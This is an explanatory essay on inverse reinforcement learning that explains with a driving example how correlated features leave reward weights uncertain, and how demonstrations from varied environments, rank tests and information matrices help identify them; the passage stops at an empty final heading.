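# Separating correlated reward features with varied environments, demonstrators and questions

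## Why correlated features leave reward weights uncertain

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number that scores each situation and action, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead estimates the reward from the behaviour of someone who acts well under it. This is attractive when people can show good behaviour more easily than they can score it. Driving is a common example, since many people can drive but few could write a formula for the right trade-off between haste and caution.

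Most applied work assumes that the reward is linear, meaning that it is a sum of features, each multiplied by an unknown weight. The researcher chooses the features, which are measured properties of a state, an action or a whole trajectory. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), for instance, fits a linear cost to human driving with features for travel speed, ride comfort, traffic rules and safety. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also assumes a linear reward, for highway traffic, and assumes that a driver's weights stay constant over time.

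When two features rise and fall together, demonstrations reveal little about the weight of each. If every quick route in the data is also a safe one, the demonstrations show that the driver likes quick, safe routes, but little about how much speed and safety each matter to the driver. A better algorithm cannot recover information that is not in the data. The remedies therefore change the data by collecting demonstrations in several environments, repeating tasks with corrections, using different demonstrators, or asking questions chosen for what the answers reveal about the weights. The amount of variation needed depends on how much the original demonstrations leave undetermined, which a researcher can calculate.

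### A driver who usually takes the better route

For example, a driver might make the same trip across town every morning. Each trip is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and a researcher measures two features of it: the time saved compared with the slowest reasonable route, and the average distance kept from pedestrians (the clearance). The ring road is quick and has no pavements, while the streets through the centre are slow and crowded, so both features are high on the ring road and low in the centre. A few mixed routes fall in between.

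Optimal behaviour alone says too little about a reward. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal. The usual repair is to model the driver as an entropy-regularised demonstrator, someone who prefers better actions but chooses with some randomness. In the simplest version the probability of a trajectory τ is

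P(τ | w) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w),

where φ(τ) is the list of total features along the trajectory, w is the list of weights, and w·φ(τ) is the total reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ) over all the trajectories open to the driver, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A route worth one unit of reward more than another is e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely.

The formula holds for whole routes even if the driver decides one junction at a time. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice models, multiplies the probabilities of the successive turns and shows that the intermediate terms cancel, leaving this exponential. The cancellation requires deterministic transitions (a given turn always leads to the same street), no discounting of later rewards, and a network in which the driver is certain to reach the destination. It fails with random transitions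 because, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes, the transition probabilities also affect the distribution of trajectories.

In this formula, the overall size of the weights is the driver's consistency. Doubling both weights describes a more consistent driver with the same priorities. The weights, and the standard errors below, are therefore in units of the driver's own randomness.

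### The information in one demonstration

Fitting the weights means choosing the w that makes the recorded trips most probable. The log-probability of one trip is w·φ(τ) − log Z(w). *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives its slope with respect to the weights as the recorded features minus the average features under the model. The best-fitting weights therefore make the modelled driver save as much time and keep as much clearance, on average, as the real driver.

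Precision depends on the curvature. Differentiating a second time removes the recorded trip altogether and leaves minus the covariance matrix of φ(τ), for trips drawn from the driver's own choice probabilities. So the information matrix of one demonstration is

I(w) = Cov_w[φ(τ)],

and n independent demonstrations supply n·I(w). The reason is not mysterious. If the driver's trips never differ in some respect, then altering the weight on that respect alters no probability, and no record of trips can bear on it. For large n the inverse of n·I(w) approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, and the square roots of its diagonal entries are their standard errors.

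Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of weights, and its eigenvalue λ is the information one demonstration gives about that combination. After n demonstrations, the standard error along the combination is 1/√(nλ), so the weakly determined direction is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. More demonstrations of the same kind do not change it, because they multiply every eigenvalue by the same factor.

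Planners often summarize the matrix with one number. The weights that fit the data about equally well form an ellipsoid around the estimate, and the three common summaries measure its size in different ways. A larger determinant means the ellipsoid has a smaller volume. The smallest eigenvalue determines the length of the longest axis. The trace of the inverse is the sum of the squared standard errors of the individual weights.

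### Two features with a correlation of 0.99

Suppose that over the driver's own trips, the time saved and the clearance each have variance one and their correlation is 0.99. The information matrix of one trip then has ones on its diagonal and 0.99 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are the sum of the two weights, with eigenvalue 1.99, and their difference, with eigenvalue 0.01, so its condition number is 199.

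After 100 trips the standard error of each weight is about 0.71. With uncorrelated features it would have been 0.10. Correlation ρ between two features multiplies the variance of each weight by 1/(1 − ρ²), which here is about 50, and so the researcher needs some 5,000 trips for the precision that 100 would otherwise have given. The cost climbs steeply as the correlation approaches one:

| Correlation | Smallest eigenvalue, 100 trips | Determinant, 100 trips | Trace of the inverse, 100 trips | Standard error of each weight | Trips needed for a standard error of 0.10 |
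|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1,900 | 0.11 | 0.23 | about 530 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 199 | 1.01 | 0.71 | about 5,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 20 | 10.0 | 2.24 | about 50,000 |

All of this imprecision comes from uncertainty about the difference between the weights. The correlation raises the standard error of their difference from 0.14 to 1.41, but lowers the standard error of their sum from 0.14 to 0.10.

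Suppose the true weights are 1 for time and 1 for clearance. In the quadratic approximation, an estimate of 1.7 for both lowers the log-likelihood by about 97 units over 100 trips, so the data rule it out. An estimate of 2 for time and 0 for clearance lowers it by one unit. The records of this driver, who cares equally about time and pedestrians, are therefore nearly as compatible with a driver who does not care about pedestrians at all.

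The three summaries respond differently to more information about the sum. Doubling it doubles the determinant, just as doubling the information about the difference would. The smallest eigenvalue does not change, and the trace of the inverse falls only from 1.005 to 1.003. A larger determinant therefore does not necessarily mean that the data better separate nearly collinear features. One advantage of the determinant is that it ranks data sets in the same order whatever units the features are measured in. Measuring time in seconds instead of minutes changes the eigenvalues and the condition number, so these are worth reporting only after the features are put on a common scale.

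### Where the simple calculation misleads

Only variation that comes from the driver's choices is informative about the reward weights. Red lights, congestion and the trip's starting point also change the features, and a covariance computed from raw records includes that variation. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the covariance of trajectory features splits exactly into a part proportional to the information matrix and a part that comes from random transitions and starting states, which carries no information about the weights. Measurement error is also noise, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns against treating satellite positioning errors as randomness in behaviour.

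Where transitions are random, the right matrix is the covariance of feature advantages. The feature advantage of an action is the expected total of the features from that point on, given the action, minus the expected total before the driver chooses. Adding these differences along a trip removes the effect of chance transitions and leaves the effect of the driver's choices. Villin and colleagues estimate the matrix by simulating trajectories from the policy that the current weights imply, which requires a model of the environment but no further demonstrations.

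Luck also makes the common estimator that matches average features less precise. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives the estimator's large-sample covariance, in which the noise is multiplied on both sides by the inverse of the information matrix. In the driving example, one trip supplies information of 0.01 about the difference between the two weights. If luck adds a variance of only 0.01 in that direction, the variance of the estimate doubles. Direct maximum likelihood would probably avoid this added variance, but the same paper shows that its objective is non-convex in general when transitions are random, and leaves open whether any method is both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

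The other weakness is that the calculation is local, because the covariance depends on the weights the researcher is trying to find. With two routes whose features differ by Δ, the information matrix is p(1 − p)·ΔΔᵀ, where p is the probability that the driver takes the first. If the driver is indifferent, p(1 − p) is 0.25. If one route is better by five units of reward, it is about 0.0066, and each trip carries roughly 38 times less information. A driver who is certain to take the ring road every day supplies no information by this measure, although the record still shows which route the driver prefers.

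Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the quadratic approximation becomes reliable once the number of demonstrations passes a threshold, which grows as the smallest eigenvalue shrinks. Other things equal, the threshold is a hundred times higher for an eigenvalue of 0.01 than for an eigenvalue of one. The approximation is therefore least reliable when the smallest eigenvalue is small, which is also when a warning is most needed. The figure of 0.71 at 100 trips is best read as an order of magnitude. It is sensible to recompute the matrix at several plausible weights, including extreme ones such as 2 and 0, to check whether the smallest eigenvalue stays small.

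### Little information and no information

More data can make up for an eigenvalue of 0.01, but not for an eigenvalue of zero. If the researcher had used a fixed linear formula to compute clearance from time saved, the correlation would be exactly one and the smallest eigenvalue would be zero. The researcher could then learn no more about the difference between the weights from a million trips than from ten. Zero eigenvalues can also arise less obviously, from features that vary only in states the driver cannot reach, or from potential shaping, a change of reward that leaves the best behaviour in a given environment unchanged.

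Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that two sets of weights produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when their difference lies in a direction of zero information, and that these directions are the same whatever the true weights are. A researcher can therefore find every unidentifiable combination before collecting any data, by computing the matrix for a demonstrator with all weights at zero, who acts purely at random. Villin and colleagues do this once, at the start of their procedure. Small nonzero eigenvalues do vary with the true weights, so they can do little harm to the estimates at one set of weights and severe harm at another.

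With nearly collinear features the weights are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine them uniquely. Limited data can still leave them uncertain, and changing the estimator helps little. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that in deterministic environments, over any small neighbourhood of possible weights, the worst-case squared error of every estimator, weighted by the information matrix, is at least of order d/n with probability one half, where d is the number of features. In the driving example, the expected weighted error after 100 trips is 0.02. Half of it comes from the sum of the weights and half from the difference, although the unweighted squared error is about 200 times as large in the difference as in the sum. A guarantee of small weighted error can therefore leave the split between time and clearance very uncertain.

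### When the ambiguity costs something

For imitating the demonstrator in the same town, it hardly matters how the weight is split between correlated features. Gleave and Habryka note that a policy whose expected features match those of the demonstrations earns the same expected reward as the demonstrator. If the reward is linear in the features, this holds for any weights, so the researcher does not need to know the right ones.

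Errors in the reward weights can matter more when a policy trained on the learned reward acts in a different environment. If u is the error in the weights, the reward lost in an environment is approximately ½·uᵀI(w)u, where I(w) is the information matrix of that environment, not of the one that supplied the data. Villin and colleagues base their transfer guarantees on this relation. An environment's information matrix measures both how much its data can reveal about a combination of weights and how much reward an error in that combination loses there. Errors are therefore largest in directions where the original environment provides little information, and they reduce reward very little as long as the policy stays in that environment.

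The earlier estimate of 2 for time and 0 for clearance, when the true weights are 1 and 1, loses about 0.01 units of reward per trip in the original town. It loses about 1 unit in a town where time saved and clearance vary independently, and about 2 in a town where the quick street runs past a school and the correlation is −0.99. These figures are rough, because the quadratic formula is less accurate for an error this large and the loss includes the demonstrator's taste for randomness. But the losses in the other two towns are a hundred or more times the loss in the first, and that ratio follows from the eigenvalues and does not depend on fine details.

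Simulations in small environments agree with the theory. Villin and colleagues generated random environments with 20 states and five actions and compared methods that learn from one environment with methods that learn from several. When rewards transferred perfectly between environments, all methods performed about equally well, and plain imitation was competitive. As the environments grew more diverse, the methods that learned from only one increasingly stalled, however many demonstrations they received. The demonstrations carried no information at all about the unidentified directions, so the experiment does not measure how quickly the problem grows when features are only nearly collinear. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) changes the estimator by adding a penalty on spurious correlations in the demonstrations. The penalty improved the performance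 of policies after transfer, but its best strength depends heavily on the data and the environment and needs tuning for each.

Good behaviour in the original environment is therefore no evidence that the weights are right. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) learned rewards from people who drove aggressively, evasively or as tailgaters in a simulator, using features for speed, lane position and closeness to other cars. There was no true reward to compare against, so the paper compared the learned policies with held-out demonstrations from the same starting states. The policies came close to the demonstrations in average speed and time spent near other cars. This is good evidence that they reproduced the driving behaviour, but it reveals very little about whether the weights divide credit correctly among the features. In *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse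 Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2021) found it unclear how far to trust the weights from an earlier analysis of human gait, even though it had reproduced walking well. They therefore simulated walkers with known weights and tested whether the method could recover them.

### Finding the cause of a weak direction

The remedy depends on why the information is missing. To begin the diagnosis, the researcher fits the weights, simulates trajectories under them, computes the information matrix, and finds the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. This eigenvector gives the combination of weights that the data constrain least. In the driving example, it is the weight on time minus the weight on clearance. With more features, the combination may involve several weights, and a table of pairwise correlations can miss it. If one feature is the sum of two independent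 features of equal variance, the three are perfectly collinear, yet no pair has a correlation above 0.71.

Reward weights may be uncertain because there are too few demonstrations. Reaching a standard error of s along a direction with eigenvalue λ takes about 1/(λs²) demonstrations. If λ is 0.5 and the target is 0.1, that is 200, and the cheapest remedy is to keep recording the same driver on the same trip. If λ is 0.01, it is 10,000, which few projects can afford. How small s has to be, and so when to stop collecting, depends on how the reward will be used. Incomplete records are a special case. *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (2018) studies fragments of a single optimal motion and finds that observing more of the trajectory can raise the rank of the matrix used to recover the weights, which adds information about a direction that had none. Repeating a complete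 demonstration cannot do this because it only rescales the matrix.

When the required number is out of reach, the next thing to establish is whether the environment contains any trajectories that would separate the features. Two runs of an ordinary planning algorithm are enough. One run looks for the route that maximises the weakly determined combination of features, here time saved minus clearance, and the other for the route that minimises it. With deterministic transitions, the gap between the two results puts a ceiling on the information from any demonstrator whatever, because a quantity that ranges over an interval has a variance of at most a quarter of the squared width. (The combination should have unit length, so for two features the difference is divided by √2.)

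Suppose the gap is 4. A demonstrator could then supply up to 4 units of information per trip, but this driver supplies 0.01. Routes that separate the two features exist, perhaps a fast street through the market or a slow lane along the river where nobody walks, but the driver almost never takes them because other routes are better on both features. Observing the same driver for more mornings would therefore add little information. Someone with other priorities might use those routes, or a different starting point might make them attractive. A researcher can also ask the driver which of the two routes is preferable, without waiting for either to appear in the records.

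If the gap is instead 0.2, the ceiling is 0.01, and the driver in the example is already as informative as anyone could be in this town. If the gap is exactly zero, the direction is unidentifiable there. In either case, replacing the driver doesn't help, and neither does asking about pairs of routes from the same map, because no two of them differ enough along this direction. The set of possible trajectories has to change, through a closed road, a new destination or another town.

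## Combining demonstrations from several environments

Trips in a second town can separate two features that rise and fall together in the first. In the town where the quick street runs past a school, time saved and clearance have a correlation of −0.99, so a driver must give up one to get more of the other. Trips there determine the difference between the two weights well and their sum badly, and trips in the original town do the opposite. If the driver has the same priorities in both towns, a researcher can fit one set of weights to all the trips.

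### Fitting one set of weights

For each environment, the researcher needs the demonstrations, the starting states and the transition dynamics. The features have to be the same measurements on the same scale in every environment, because standardising them separately would make a weight of 1 mean something different in each.

The researcher starts with a guess at the weights. A planning algorithm works out how a driver with those weights would behave in each environment, and so the average features per trip under the model. For each environment, the researcher subtracts these averages from the recorded ones and multiplies the difference by the number of trips. The sum of the results over all environments is the slope of the log-likelihood. The researcher moves the weights along the slope, plans again in every environment, and repeats until the slope is zero.

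The information matrices add because the log-likelihoods add. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) treats trajectories as independent, so their joint probability is a product with one factor per trajectory. Nothing in that product requires the factors to come from the same environment. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum, and the second derivative of a sum is the sum of the second derivatives. With nₑ demonstrations from environment e, the total information is

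I(w) = Σₑ nₑ·Iₑ(w),

where every matrix is computed at the same weights.

Suppose that each feature has variance one in both towns and the researcher records 50 trips in each town. The off-diagonal entries cancel, and each weight has a standard error of 0.10, compared with 0.71 for 100 trips in the first town alone. An uneven split of 90 trips in the first town and 10 in the second still reduces the standard error to about 0.16.

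Fitting each town separately and averaging the estimates works much worse than fitting the towns jointly. Suppose the true weights are 1 for time and 1 for clearance. The first town gives an estimate of 2 and 0, and the second gives 2 and 2. Each estimate is wrong only in the direction that its town barely determines. The plain average is 2 and 1, whereas weighting each estimate by its information matrix gives about 1.01 and 1.00, which is close to what the joint fit would find.

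A joint fit has to match the driver's average features only in total, not in each town, so the modelled driver may save too much time in one town and too little in the other. If the gaps are larger than chance would produce, the driver probably has different priorities in the two towns or cares about something the features leave out. A driver who chooses more carelessly in an unfamiliar town has a similar effect, because their weights are smaller there. Adding the matrices makes sense only if one set of weights fits both records.

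When transitions are random, the exponential formula for whole routes no longer holds. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends a model based on causal entropy, which measures only the randomness of the demonstrator's choices, given the state at the time of each choice. The ordinary entropy of a trajectory also includes the randomness of the transitions, which differs between environments for reasons unrelated to the reward. When transitions are deterministic, the two methods give the same result.

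### What one environment leaves free

Some ambiguities remain however many trips the researcher records in one environment. Suppose the driver's reward has a third feature, the height gained along each street, which is negative downhill. Every route from home to the office gains the same total height, so the weight on this feature doesn't affect which route the driver chooses, and the researcher can't infer it from the trips.

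Height gained is an example of a potential shaping term. To build one, take any function v that assigns a number to each state, called the potential. Then add to the reward of each action the potential of the current state, minus the discounted average potential of the next state:

v(s) − γ·Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a)·v(s′).

Here T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the discount factor γ, a number below one, multiplies the demonstrator's rewards for each step of delay. Along a trajectory, the potentials of later states cancel on average, leaving only the potential of the starting state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that shaping adds the same amount to the value of every action available in a state. The choice probabilities depend only on the differences between these values, so shaping leaves them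 unchanged.

For an entropy-regularised demonstrator, shaping is essentially the only ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any policy π and any function v, exactly one reward produces that policy and has v as its value function:

r(s,a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a)·v(s′).

The value function v is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from each state onwards, including the bonus for randomness, and λ sets the size of that bonus. Knowing the policy exactly fixes the first term but leaves v completely free. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With 18 states and 5 actions, the reward has 90 entries. The policy supplies 72 independent numbers, four for each state, because the five probabilities in a state add up to one. That leaves 18 unknowns, one for each state.

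*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to 2002 work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar on models of repeated choice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend it to continuous states and actions, where the only other undetectable changes are to rewards that the demonstrator has no chance of encountering.

Cao and colleagues also show that a reward can fit a policy closely and still be wrong. They ran a fitting procedure from six random starting points on the exact policy of an agent with 10 states and 5 actions. The procedure reproduced the policy almost perfectly but recovered the wrong reward. Adding a second policy, from an agent with a different discount factor, made the reward errors about ten times smaller.

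Restrictions on the reward can partly replace a second environment. If the reward does not change over time and the demonstrator faces a known deadline, behaviour changes as the deadline approaches, and those changes give information about the value function. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which one such environment determines the reward up to a constant. Among other conditions, the demonstrator must be able to reach every state, and the available sequences of actions must let it spend sufficiently varied amounts of time in each.

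### The rank test for two environments

Now suppose that the same reward governs behaviour in a second environment with different dynamics. Each policy gives its own expression for the reward, with its own unknown value function. The two expressions have to agree for every state and action, so

[v₁(s) − γ₁·Σₛ′ T₁(s′|s,a)·v₁(s′)] − [v₂(s) − γ₂·Σₛ′ T₂(s′|s,a)·v₂(s′)] = λ·log π₂(a|s) − λ·log π₁(a|s).

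If |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, these are |S|·|A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. The policies give the right-hand side. Solving for v₁ and substituting it into the first expression gives the reward.

The solution is unique up to a constant unless some other reward change is a shaping term in both environments. Cao and colleagues rule this out by requiring the pair of environments to be value-distinguishing, which means that a potential in the first and a potential in the second can produce the same shaping term only when at least one of them is constant. The constant always remains undetermined, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes behaviour in a process that continues indefinitely.

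Their paper does not say how to check the condition, but *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a calculation. For each action, the calculation places I − γ₁T₁ beside I − γ₂T₂, where I is the identity matrix and T₁ and T₂ hold that action's transition probabilities. It then stacks the results for all actions into one matrix with 2|S| columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, which is one less than the number of columns because the constant cannot be determined. A third environment adds |S| columns and raises the required rank to 3|S| − 1.

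The test needs the dynamics and discount factors but no demonstrations, so a researcher can run it before collecting any. If the test fails, the number of columns minus the rank is the number of independent reward changes, including the constant, that demonstrations from the two environments cannot reveal.

Rolland and colleagues first tried the test on random transition matrices with 18 states and 5 actions. For all 100 random seeds the rank was 35, exactly the 2 × 18 − 1 required. This is an easy case, since two environments drawn at random have little structure in common. Their gridworld, with 100 cells and four moves, is closer to a real choice of environments. With probability α, the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one. Changing α from 0.4 to 0.2 was enough to pass the test, and the calculation recovered the reward up to a constant, even though the map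 and the goal were the same. The second environment can therefore be the same place with different dynamics. Rolland and colleagues point out that one person who adapts as the environment changes, such as a driver before and during roadworks, would also be enough.

Both experiments used exact policies and dynamics, so they show that the reward is identifiable but not how many demonstrations are needed to estimate it. The rank is also very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities. The argument requires a demonstrator whose action probabilities reflect how much better one action is than another. Rolland and colleagues extend it from entropy-based models to a wider class of such demonstrators, but not to one who always takes the best action.

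Combining environments also assumes, less obviously, that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, a second environment may not help, however different it is from the first. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that a shaping term computed from the actual next state leaves the best policy unchanged under any dynamics. Features that measure progress, such as distance covered towards a goal, are often shaping terms of this kind.

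### Variables that the demonstrator cannot influence

Many environments contain variables that the demonstrator cannot influence, such as the weather, customer demand or stock prices. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, not on the action or the rest of the state. They prove that if a state contains such a variable, no number of environments is enough to identify an unrestricted reward, even up to a constant.

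Suppose the driver receives a bonus on every rainy day. No choice of route makes rain more or less likely, so the expected bonus is the same whatever the driver does. A researcher could record the driver in a dozen towns with different climates and learn nothing about the bonus. Rain may still affect the driver's behaviour by making some roads slow, and the demonstrations carry information about that effect.

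The same reasoning explains why an unidentified reward can still transfer. In a new town the learned reward may contain a spurious bonus for rain, but the driver cannot influence the rain there either, so the error does not change any decision. According to Rolland and colleagues, two environments generalise to a third exactly when every reward change that is a shaping term in both is also a shaping term in the third. In the rank calculation, this means that adding the third environment raises the rank by exactly |S|, so demonstrations there would not narrow down the reward any further. The condition would fail if the driver in the new town could choose which day to travel. The bonus for rain would then affect that choice, and the old demonstrations contain no information about its size.

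Rolland and colleagues tested combining demonstrations in a windy gridworld, where the wind pushes the agent one extra step in a random direction. Each additional environment with a different wind distribution reduced the ambiguity in the reward until there were four, and further environments reduced it no more. The reward was never identifiable, but the one learned from four environments gave the optimal policy under a new wind distribution. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of environments needed depends on how many values the wind can take.

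Their investment model is less artificial. A firm chooses how much to invest, given its capital and a productivity level it cannot influence. Capital and productivity each take 20 values, so there are 400 states. The two environments differ only in the size of the productivity shocks, 0.02 in one and 0.04 in the other. The rank was 552, below the 799 needed for identification, but the learned reward still met the condition for transfer to a third environment with shocks of 0.6.

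A rank of 552 means that 248 independent reward changes are undetectable, compared with 400 when using one environment. The exogenous variable accounts for only 20 of the 248, one for each productivity level, and further environments can never remove these. The other 228 most likely remain because the two environments are so alike, and further environments might remove them.

### Rewards built from a few features

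An unrestricted reward for the investment model has 8,000 entries, while a linear reward has one unknown per feature. A linear reward also excludes most shaping terms, because they are not weighted sums of the chosen features. Rolland and colleagues therefore add the features to the rank test.

The researcher first checks that the d features are linearly independent over all states and actions, since no behaviour can separate the weights of linearly dependent features. The researcher then checks whether some weighted sum of the features is constant. For example, indicators for motorways, streets and lanes sum to one if every road is exactly one of these. Next, the researcher extends the matrix with d more columns for the weights and one more row for each state-action pair. The original rows require the potentials to give the same shaping term in both environments, and the new rows require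 that term to be a weighted sum of the features.

If no weighted sum of the features is constant, a rank of 2|S| + d means that the weights are determined exactly. If one is constant, the reward is identifiable up to that constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| + d − 1. (All this assumes a process without an end. If a trip ends on arrival, a constant reward per road does affect behaviour, because it makes longer routes more or less attractive.)

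The result connects the two kinds of ambiguity. Demonstrations cannot identify the weights along a direction if the reward it produces is a shaping term in every environment. The information matrices lead to the same conclusion, because they have no negative eigenvalues and the total information about a direction is therefore zero only if every environment contributes zero. Two features that are perfectly collinear over every available route are a special case of this shaping ambiguity, since some combination of them has the same total on every route from a given start.

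The potential can differ between environments. In the driving example, adding demonstrations with a new home and a new office does not help identify the weight on height gained, since all routes between the new addresses gain the same total height. A choice between two car parks at different heights would help identify it.

For the same reason, one good environment can be more informative than several poor ones. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two small gridworlds that share the same two features but have different layouts. Unlimited feedback in the first gridworld leaves a wider range of possible rewards, some of which fail in the second. Feedback in the second gives a reward that works in both. A new environment is useful if its available trajectories differ in total features in a direction that the other environments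 lack.

Features also resolve much of the problem with exogenous variables. The weight on "speed while it is raining" can be identifiable because the driver controls speed, although the weight on "it is raining" remains unidentifiable. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues used the firm's output, its capital after depreciation, and its investment as features, with true weights of 1, 1 and −1. The rank was 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, so the weights are exactly identifiable under the extended test, and the calculation recovered them.

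The model's equations make this success look less secure. Next period's capital is the sum of the second and third features, so present capital minus discounted future capital is a weighted sum of those two features. It is also a shaping term, with capital as the potential, so adding it to the reward would not change investment. With depreciation of 10% and a discount factor of 0.9, for example, weights of 1, 1.21 and −1.90 would lead to the same investment as 1, 1 and −1. This holds in both environments, whatever the size of the productivity shocks, because the shocks do not affect how capital accumulates. The full rank probably comes from rounding capital to 20 values, which makes the relation inexact. If so, real data would determine this combination of weights poorly. A second environment with a different depreciation rate would separate the two weights.

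The rank test also cannot measure how much a second town improves the estimates for features such as time saved and clearance, which are almost perfectly correlated in the first town but still identifiable from it alone. The summed information matrix measures this improvement.

### A separate reward for each environment

People who design rewards by hand face a similar problem. A designer usually tunes one reward until the robot behaves well in every training environment, but a change that improves behavior in one environment often worsens it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) presents a method that instead infers a common reward from separate rewards the designer writes for each environment.

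They infer the true reward from the behaviour that each separate reward produces in its own environment. A reward written for one environment can have almost any weight on a feature that makes no difference there, so its weights are poor evidence about the true ones, and they do not average the rewards. In their model, a designer is more likely to write a given reward if the trajectory it leads to in that environment scores highly under the true reward. As with demonstrations, each environment contributes one likelihood, and multiplying these together with a prior gives a probability distribution over the true weights. The robot then plans with the average of that distribution.

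Ratner and colleagues compared designing a reward separately for each environment with the usual approach of designing one reward for all of them jointly. They tested 30 participants in a gridworld and 60 on a simulated robot arm. Separate design took 51.4% less time on average, and the resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the true reward lost by not behaving optimally.

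In a follow-up with 3, 5, 7 or 9 gridworld environments, separate design again led to lower regret overall, but it was significantly faster only with five environments. Another follow-up varied how many of the five terrain types appeared in each environment. Separate design did better when three or four were present. It did about as well as joint design with two, where the trade-off is trivial under either method, and with all five, where the designer has to weigh every terrain type at once even in a single environment. Both experiments compare two ways of writing rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about how many environments are enough to determine the weights.

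A third follow-up is more relevant to that question. For each environment, Ratner and colleagues computed the feasible set, which is the set of all rewards that produce the desired trajectory. They then compared groups of five environments whose feasible sets were large or small and overlapped a lot or a little. Regret was lowest when both the sets and their intersection were small, and highest when both were large. Every group was the same size, so the difference came from how tightly the environments jointly constrained the reward. But there was only one group of each type, so some of the effect may be due to the particular maps.

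The participants also had an easier task than a real designer, because they could see the trajectory their reward was supposed to produce. A designer who has to decide what good behaviour looks like in each environment may be less consistent, and the separate rewards could then imply different true weights.

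## How different the environments must be

How much a second environment narrows down the weights depends on how differently the features vary there and on how many of the demonstrations come from it.

### Moving ten trips to another town

Suppose the researcher can record 100 trips. In the first town, time saved and clearance have a correlation of 0.99, and the weakly determined direction is the difference between their weights, scaled to unit length. If each feature has variance one, a trip in a town with correlation ρ supplies 1 − ρ units of information about this direction. A hundred trips in the first town therefore supply one unit and give a standard error of 1.0. If the researcher moves ten trips to a second town, the remaining 90 supply 0.9 units and the ten supply 10(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation in the second town.

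| Correlation in the second town | Information along the weak direction | Standard error | Expected loss in a third town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 1.9 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 5.9 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 10.9 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| −0.99 | 20.8 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The last column shows what the improvement is worth if a policy trained on the learned reward then drives in a third town, where the correlation is −0.99. Averaging the earlier formula for lost reward over the errors that the recorded trips are likely to leave gives

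expected loss ≈ ½·tr(I_new·I_total⁻¹),

where I_new is the information matrix of one trip in the third town, I_total is the summed information from all 100 trips, and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The formula assumes small errors, so the figures near the top of the table are rough.

Even a correlation of 0.9 in the second town nearly halves the loss. Although 0.9 and 0.99 are both very high correlations, a trip at 0.9 supplies ten times as much information about the difference between the weights as a trip at 0.99. A trip in a town where the features are uncorrelated supplies a hundred times as much, which equals the information in the whole original data set. Each further trip then helps less. Ten uncorrelated trips bring the standard error down to 0.30, and halving it again takes about 44.

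The number of environments matters much less. If the researcher spreads the 100 trips over ten towns that differ in size, climate and street plan, but the correlation is 0.99 in every town, the total is still one unit and the standard error is still 1.0.

The researcher can also use the last column to decide how much variation is enough. Bringing the expected loss in the third town down to 0.1 takes about 10 units of information along the weak direction. The researcher can get this by moving five of the 100 trips to a town with a correlation of −0.99, or nine to a town with a correlation of zero. With a correlation of 0.9, practically all 100 trips would have to move. Staying in the first town would take about 1,000 trips.

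The features have to vary by a useful amount as well as independently. Correlation is enough to compare these towns only because each feature has variance one in all of them. In a small town where the features are uncorrelated but each has a variance of 0.01, a trip gives 0.01 units of information about the difference. That is the same as in the first town, so moving ten trips from there to the small town would add no information about the difference.

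How much each trip reveals also depends on the driver's weights. Suppose the second town offers two routes, and one saves two more units of time but has two units less clearance. A driver who weights time and clearance equally is indifferent between the routes, and each trip supplies 2 units of information about the difference between the weights. A driver with a weight of 2 on time and 0 on clearance takes the quick route 98% of the time, and each trip supplies only 0.14 units. A useful environment therefore offers routes that the driver finds almost equally good. The researcher should plan for whichever plausible weights would make the trips least informative.

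### Two environments that pass the rank test and still mislead

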